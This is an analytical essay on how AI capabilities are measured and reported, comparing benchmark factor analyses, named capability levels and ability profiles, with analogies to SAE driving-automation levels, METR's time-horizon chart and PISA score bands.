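In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variation, predicting the next word of a text for 31%, and reasoning for 17%. The sample was small and the statistical fit was poor, although a second method better suited to small samples gave similar factors. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, a difference that a single rank would not show. However, few users care about raw text prediction, and comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51.

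Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests, and their results pointed to one general factor. It accounted for 65.6% of the variation, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, a mixture of specialist knowledge and reading. The 591 models remained after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862, and looser filters that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models gave very similar results. They concede that their tests resembled one another and included nothing spatial, which may have inflated the general factor.

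Newer analyses mostly agree that one dimension dominates. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explains about half of the variation in the data behind its index. The second is borderline significant, and the rest look like noise. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 within a category. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

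Creative work seems to follow this pattern too. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six creative domains, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation. With differences in fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) removed, one factor still accounted for 76.8%. Creativity may therefore be a second general dimension that a single overall rank would miss. But the reasoning measure may instead have been too noisy to remove everything that reasoning and creativity have in common.

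### How much of the agreement is just progress?

Epoch AI points out that systems released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations between benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. For 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variation. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variation on each benchmark. After Krakauer subtracted that trend, the first component still captured 77%.

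Krakauer also looked at separate periods, using four of the benchmarks. The share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% for four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. But the scores of four models can't vary in more than three independent directions, and he accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

After he removed the general component, the correlations between his benchmarks averaged −0.24. He takes the negative values as a sign of specialization hidden under the general factor. The average is weak evidence for that, because subtracting a shared component from five tests that contribute equally to it necessarily leaves an average correlation of about −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and coding (0.53),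 are more informative.

A dominant factor can also have two different causes. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives success everywhere, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much alike in both, but in the contingent world a single rank would predict poorly for any system whose developer had focused on an unusual mix of abilities. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in Claude models, which were excellent at agentic coding but not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

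### Ranking systems and predicting items

All of these analyses compare systems by their averages on whole tests, which leave out the differences that matter for a single task. Suppose three systems score 30%, 50% and 70% on one test and 40%, 60% and 80% on another. A single factor, with one number per system, would account for all of the variation in these scores, but it wouldn't help anyone guess which half of the first test the middle system got right.

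Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a game of finding tokens hidden in boxes, with the full history of moves in view. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of them. Its overall rank was the same in both versions, so nobody could have predicted the gap from it.

This doesn't show that a system needs several ability scores. A single score could still predict results on individual items well if the evaluator also knew how hard each item was. Ge and colleagues forecast coding agents' results using one total ability per agent. Their forecasts were much better when they estimated each task's difficulty from the agents' own results than when they had to estimate it from ratings. For coding at least, better estimates of a new task's difficulty may improve forecasts more than extra ability scores would.

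A single rank therefore works well for choosing between systems, particularly when they are years apart. Choosing tasks for one system requires ratings of the tasks. For that purpose, the extra dimensions clearly improve predictions on familiar tasks and modestly improve them on new benchmarks.

### What five bands lose

A named level is also less precise than a score. In this example, one ability is measured on a scale from 0 to 5 that is divided into five equal bands, and the characteristic curve has a slope of 2. The table compares each system's actual chance of success on a task at demand 3.5 with the chance forecast by someone who knows only the system's band and assumes its ability is at the midpoint.

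| System's ability | Band | Real chance of success | Forecast from the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 3 to 4 | 31% | 50% |
| 3.9 | 3 to 4 | 69% | 50% |
| 4.1 | 4 to 5 | 77% | 88% |

The first two systems get the same forecast even though they differ by 38 percentage points. The last two differ by 8 points, but their forecasts differ by 38 points because a cut score falls between them.

Replacing each system's ability score with the midpoint of its band loses little information on average across the whole scale. If abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 5, the midpoints preserve 96% of the variation between systems. The loss affects comparisons between systems with similar abilities, and the leading systems that a buyer is comparing are usually close together.

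Grouping the task ratings into bands has a similar effect. For a system at ability 2.5 and tasks spread evenly from 0 to 5, exact demands would give an AUROC of 0.94 and five bands would give 0.92. If all the tasks lie between 2 and 3, exact demands would give 0.66 and the bands 0.50, because every task is in the same band. ADeLe has little advantage over named levels here, because its demand ratings are whole numbers and only its ability scores are finer.

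### A test that would be fair to both

A fair test would use both approaches to forecast how the same systems will perform on the same new tasks, and would record every forecast before any system attempts a task. Supporters of levels would first have to settle questions that Morris and colleagues left open, such as how many tasks count as "most". They would also need a rule for assigning tasks to levels.

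Profiles differ from named levels in having several dimensions and finer steps. Comparing only profiles with levels couldn't show which difference mattered, so the test needs four predictors.

| | Coarse steps | Fine steps |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension | a named level for each system and each task | one ability for each system and one difficulty for each task |
| Several dimensions | a named level on every dimension | a full ability profile and demand profile |

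If the lower left cell did as well as the lower right, evaluators could keep the dimensions and publish them as labels. If the upper right did as well, they could drop the profile and focus on measuring difficulty.

All four predictors should have task ratings from the same rater, the same information about answer format, and the same past results for turning ratings into probabilities. If the profile had thousands of past results and the ladder had none, the comparison would mostly measure the value of those results. One round could allow no past results, to match the position of a buyer who has only a published label or profile, and another could allow a few hundred. People should also make forecasts, some with the label and some with the profile, because a person who knows the work may add a good deal to either.

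The choice of tasks could decide the outcome in advance. Tasks that demand a bit of everything favor named levels, while tasks with one extreme demand and little else favor a profile. The organizers should therefore sample from work that people give to AI systems. They should calculate AUROC within each system and report separately how well each method ranks the systems, so that readers don't mistake success at one for success at the other.

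The test would have to be fairly large, since the gap in AUROC on new benchmarks may be only about 0.03. With 500 successes and 500 failures, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.016. Comparing methods on the same tasks reduces the error in the difference. Tasks from one source tend to share quirks, so a thousand tasks from 50 workplaces would be much better evidence than a thousand from two.

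## What is lost when a named level gives way to a profile?

Even if profiles always gave the most accurate forecasts, a headline, a contract clause or a safety rule would still have room for only about one fact about an AI system.

### Names as triggers

A legal duty either applies or doesn't, so a rule has to turn a quantity that varies smoothly into a yes or a no. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

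A model just under the threshold avoids the presumption, although it is hardly safer than one just over it. The law makes the threshold less strict by letting a developer argue that its model doesn't belong in the class and letting the Commission add a smaller model to it.

Training computation is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the time horizon, notes that many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on measures of specific capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two named thresholds, High and Critical. Once a model reaches High in a field such as biology, OpenAI promises not to release it without sufficient safeguards. At Critical, the promise also covers development. In biology, High means roughly that a model could give a novice meaningful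 help in creating a known biological threat. A demand scale might make that definition more precise, but someone would still have to decide at what number the company must act.

Named levels also let pollsters ask the public the same question years apart, which would probably be hard to do with a profile. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) did this with the levels of driving automation, the model for the "Levels of AGI" ladder. Because its definitions stayed fixed for seven years, it could show that American drivers' trust in Level 2 had risen while trust in Levels 4 and 5 had fallen. In 2025, 47% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions at Level 2, compared with 81% at Level 5.

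But the foundation first had to explain the levels to every respondent in a video, and the analysis left out anyone who didn't then claim at least some understanding of them. The researchers still doubted that the levels matched how drivers think about their cars.

### What drivers make of six levels

The engineering association SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself but may alert the driver to take over. At Level 4, it needs no supervision under certain conditions, such as on particular roads.

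*Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, tested whether people could work out their own duties from such definitions. In July 2018, the researchers asked 292 people which of four tasks they would still perform at each level: braking and accelerating, steering, watching the road, and responding in an emergency. Each task earned a point if the respondent correctly ticked it or left it blank, so random ticking would earn 2 out of 4 on average. With the definitions in front of them, respondents averaged 2.77.

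Respondents did best at the two ends of the scale and worst on the upper-middle levels. On a consumer-friendly version of Level 4 called "Conditional Self-Driving", they averaged only 1.62, less than random ticking would have scored. The sample was far from typical, since respondents were over 60 on average and had found the survey through university websites. Rewording the levels didn't solve the problem, as the new names and definitions worked better than the official ones on two of the six levels and worse on two others. Seppelt and colleagues suggested that consumers might need only two words, "driving" and "riding".

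Drivers are more likely to see a product name than a level. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, asked people about several Level 2 systems identified only by name. According to InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot*, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and 27% for Cadillac's Super Cruise. Of the three, only Super Cruise was designed for hands-free driving. IIHS warned in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) that such names can mislead drivers about how attentive they should be.

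The order is different among people who use these systems regularly. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2024) reports that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating the system as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPilot Assist. Each system's design seems to matter as well as its name, though the owners also differ. All three are Level 2, so these large differences in trust can't be predicted from the level.

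What drivers are first told about a system can shape their beliefs even after they use it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an experiment with 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. They all drove with the same system, but some had learned about it as "AutonoDrive" and others as "DriveAssist". Many of the differences between the two groups' beliefs persisted after the drive, and some grew. The foundation concluded that training inflates expectations when it stresses what a system can do without giving equal attention to its limits. Because the groups received different training as well as different names, the experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the training.

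Specialists make mistakes too. Streetsblog's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) argues that a polling company, an MIT research group and a driver-education group got the main question about the levels in their survey so wrong that the answers were essentially meaningless. The word "level" can also suggest that a car has passed a test. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) quotes the SAE standard's statement that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent.

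*From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) defends the levels as "a very solid basis" that engineers should improve rather than replace. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) also considers them useful to regulators and manufacturers, but argues that a driver's daily safety depends more on which features are switched on at that moment. This distinction seems fair, because engineers and regulators can look up a definition, while a driver may know only the number or the brand name.

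The label "Expert" could mislead AI users in much the same way. A system rated Expert under Morris and colleagues' levels can still be very bad at some tasks, but a customer could easily take the label to mean they can stop checking its work.

### What people hear in "4"

Numbers can be just as misleading as named levels. A system with an ability of 4 normally solves only half of the items at step 4, though readers may take the number to mean that it can do them reliably. If its characteristic curve has a slope of 1, it solves 73% of items at step 3 and doesn't reach 90% until the demand falls to about 1.8. With a slope of 2, it reaches 90% at about 2.9. A buyer who needs 90% reliability therefore needs to know the slope too, and a profile that lists only abilities doesn't include it.

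METR's time horizon is a scale that has become popular. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes its chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and reports that AI companies compete for higher scores. Naam thinks the chart is badly misleading, but says it has been one of the clearest ways to communicate rapid growth in AI's abilities.

In January 2026, one of the chart's creators listed common misreadings of it in a note published by METR (2026). A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, but many people think it means that an AI can work alone for five hours. The AI is usually much faster than a person. A manager also can't hand over every task below the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, since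 the remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to fix.

The chart also looks more precise than it is. METR's figure of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The figure also doesn't transfer to other kinds of work. When METR applied the same method to using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Marcus says that a 16-hour horizon is no evidence that a system could watch a new two-hour film and discuss it sensibly.

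These corrections didn't end the confusion. When METR updated the chart in November 2026, MIT Technology Review still described the original as often misinterpreted and blamed its complex measures, according to Newsroom America. Thompson (2026) argues in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* that a measure loses precision as it gains popularity.

Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because the measure's familiar unit also misleads readers. They already know what five hours of work means, so they assume that meaning and don't look for METR's. If METR had published log-odds instead, nobody would have made this mistake, but hardly anyone would have quoted the result.

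Profiles can also mislead when evaluators draw them as radar charts, as they often do. Readers tend to notice the area of the shape, which depends on the order of the spokes. With four spokes, abilities of 4, 4, 1 and 1 enclose an area of 12.5, but the same abilities in the order 4, 1, 4 and 1 enclose an area of 8. The area also quadruples when every ability doubles.

*Off the Radar* (Albo, Lanir and colleagues, 2016) compared radar charts with two other circular designs showing the same data. People used the radar charts least effectively and liked them least. This is a reason to show profiles in another chart, such as plain bars, but it doesn't count against profiles themselves.

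A reader who understands the chart still has to guess what the system will do next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 judgements on 79 tasks. People saw whether a question had been answered correctly and judged what that implied about another question. Their guesses followed consistent patterns that language models often didn't match. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had led them to expect too much.

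Neither study gave one group a label and another a profile, so neither shows which leads to better decisions. Still, a label such as "Expert" seems likely to encourage that kind of overconfidence, and a profile to restrain it.

### A scale with bands drawn on it

Educational testers have long reported results both on a continuous scale and in named bands. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, reports each country's average score in mathematics, such as 489. It also divides the scale into eight levels, from 1c at the bottom to 6 at the top, and describes what pupils at each level can typically do.

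In the 2022 PISA mathematics test, Level 2 ran from 420.07 to 482.38 points. Pupils at this level can recognize, without direct instructions, how to represent a simple situation mathematically, such as comparing the total length of two routes or converting prices into another currency. The OECD treats Level 2 as the baseline for taking part fully in society, and 69% of pupils across its member countries reached it. A minister can quote that result in parliament while researchers still use the underlying scores.

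PISA also attaches a success rate to its bands. It places an item at the score where a pupil has a 62% chance of answering it correctly, instead of the even odds that usually define difficulty. Each band is about 0.8 log-odds units wide. On Rasch curves, that gives these chances for Level 2:

| Pupil's score | Easiest items in the band | Hardest items in the band |
|---|---|---|
| 420, the bottom of Level 2 | 62% | 42% |
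| 482, the top of Level 2 | 78% | 62% |

A pupil who has only just reached PISA's Level 2 should solve about half of a set of items spread evenly across the level's difficulty band, and a pupil at the top of the level should solve about 70%. These figures are approximate because recent rounds of PISA also let items differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply they separate stronger pupils from weaker ones. Level 2 therefore has a minimum success rate, which no level on the "Levels of AGI" ladder has.

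The 62% success rate is a convention, and it affects the results. Odds of 62 to 38 correspond to 0.49 log-odds units, or about 38 points on this scale. If PISA used even odds instead, every item would move down by 38 points, more than half a band, with the same pupils and questions. AI evaluators could also choose success rates that help their readers. For the system with an ability of 4 and a slope of 1, they could print "1.8 at 90% reliability" beside the 4.

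### Who decides where a band begins?

A PISA level boundary, such as 420 points, doesn't mark any special change in a pupil's ability. PISA's experts chose how many levels to have and where to start, made the middle levels equally wide, and then wrote the descriptions by studying the items that fell into each level. The descriptions therefore summarize what each level contains, but they aren't evidence that the boundaries are in the right places.

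Other tests need a cut score with consequences, such as the pass mark for a medical licence. In the Angoff method, each expert imagines a candidate who barely deserves to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each item correctly. On a four-item test, one expert might estimate 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 2.4. If a second expert's estimates add up to 2.9, the cut score is the average of the two totals, 2.65 out of 4, or about 66%. The experts usually discuss their estimates, look at real candidates' results and then estimate again.

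In the bookmark method, each expert goes through the items from easiest to hardest and stops where a barely qualified candidate would no longer have, say, a two-thirds chance of success. That fraction is another convention. In the 1992 survey of adult literacy in the United States, adults counted as able to do a task only if they had an 80% chance of success. In 2005 a committee of the US National Academies recommended 67% instead, which makes the same adults look more capable.

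In 1978 the statistician Gene Glass argued, in *Standards and Criteria*, that all methods for setting pass marks are arbitrary. The testing specialist W. James Popham replied that a pass mark can rest on judgement without being capricious. Both points seem right. Careful experts can rule out absurd pass marks, but they can't prove that 66% is correct and 63% is wrong.

The dispute has continued over the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test of American pupils with bands named Basic, Proficient and Advanced. In 1999 a National Academies committee called the procedure for setting those bands "fundamentally flawed". The names also mislead many people into assuming that a pupil below Proficient is behind for their grade, although the government's statisticians warn that Proficient doesn't mean working at grade level.

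The experts' task would be harder with AI systems. Teachers have met many pupils who barely pass, so they have some idea of which questions such a pupil will miss. Few people have a similar idea of what a barely Expert AI system will miss, since it may solve an olympiad problem and then miscount the objects in a photograph.

### Three AI schemes between a label and a profile

The OECD has also built scales for AI. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) rates state-of-the-art AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, vision and manipulating objects. Each scale has five levels with written descriptions, and the top level represents human-equivalent ability. Experts placed the systems of late 2024 at Level 3 on four scales (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and at Level 2 on the other five.

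These indicators use PISA's descriptions without its measurements. The experts drew on published benchmarks and their own judgement, but the levels are not based on a continuous score. A policymaker can learn that AI is at Level 3 in language, but not whether it has barely reached that level or is close to the next. The levels also have no stated success rate.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems as a percentage of that standard. The score covers ten equally weighted domains drawn from a theory of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The breakdown by domain is more useful than the total. GPT-5 earned all 10 points for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, and skill in mathematics can't make up for being unable to remember. Hendrycks and colleagues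 warn that a high total could hide a crippling weakness.

GPT-5's score of 57% also doesn't show that it was a little over halfway to AGI, though people will be tempted to read it that way. That reading would be correct only if the ten domains were equally important and each remaining point took as much effort as the last. Weighting the domains equally is a choice.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) keeps ten cognitive faculties separate, including perception, learning, memory and social cognition. It proposes giving AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same tasks, then showing where each system falls in the range of human results for each faculty. The result is much closer to a profile than the 2023 ladder was. But it still measures systems against people, so it can't distinguish between two systems that both outperform everyone in the sample. The company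 launched the framework with a public contest to build tests for five faculties that it thought existing tests covered poorly.

| Scheme | What is continuous | What has a name or description | What the publication measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD indicators | nothing; each scale has five ordered steps | every step on nine scales | the state of the art in late 2024, partly by expert judgement |
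| *A Definition of AGI* | a total from 0% to 100% and ten domain scores | AGI, at 100% | GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| DeepMind's 2026 framework | a system's position in the human range, for each faculty | ten faculties | a procedure to follow, with tests still to be built |

All three schemes rate systems, but none places individual workplace tasks on the same scale. PISA places its questions on the same scale as its students, so it can attach a success rate to a band. Zhou and colleagues' rubrics already describe each step in words and rate individual items. To turn them into PISA-style bands, evaluators would have to choose a success rate, set the cut scores and test the bands on tasks outside the battery.
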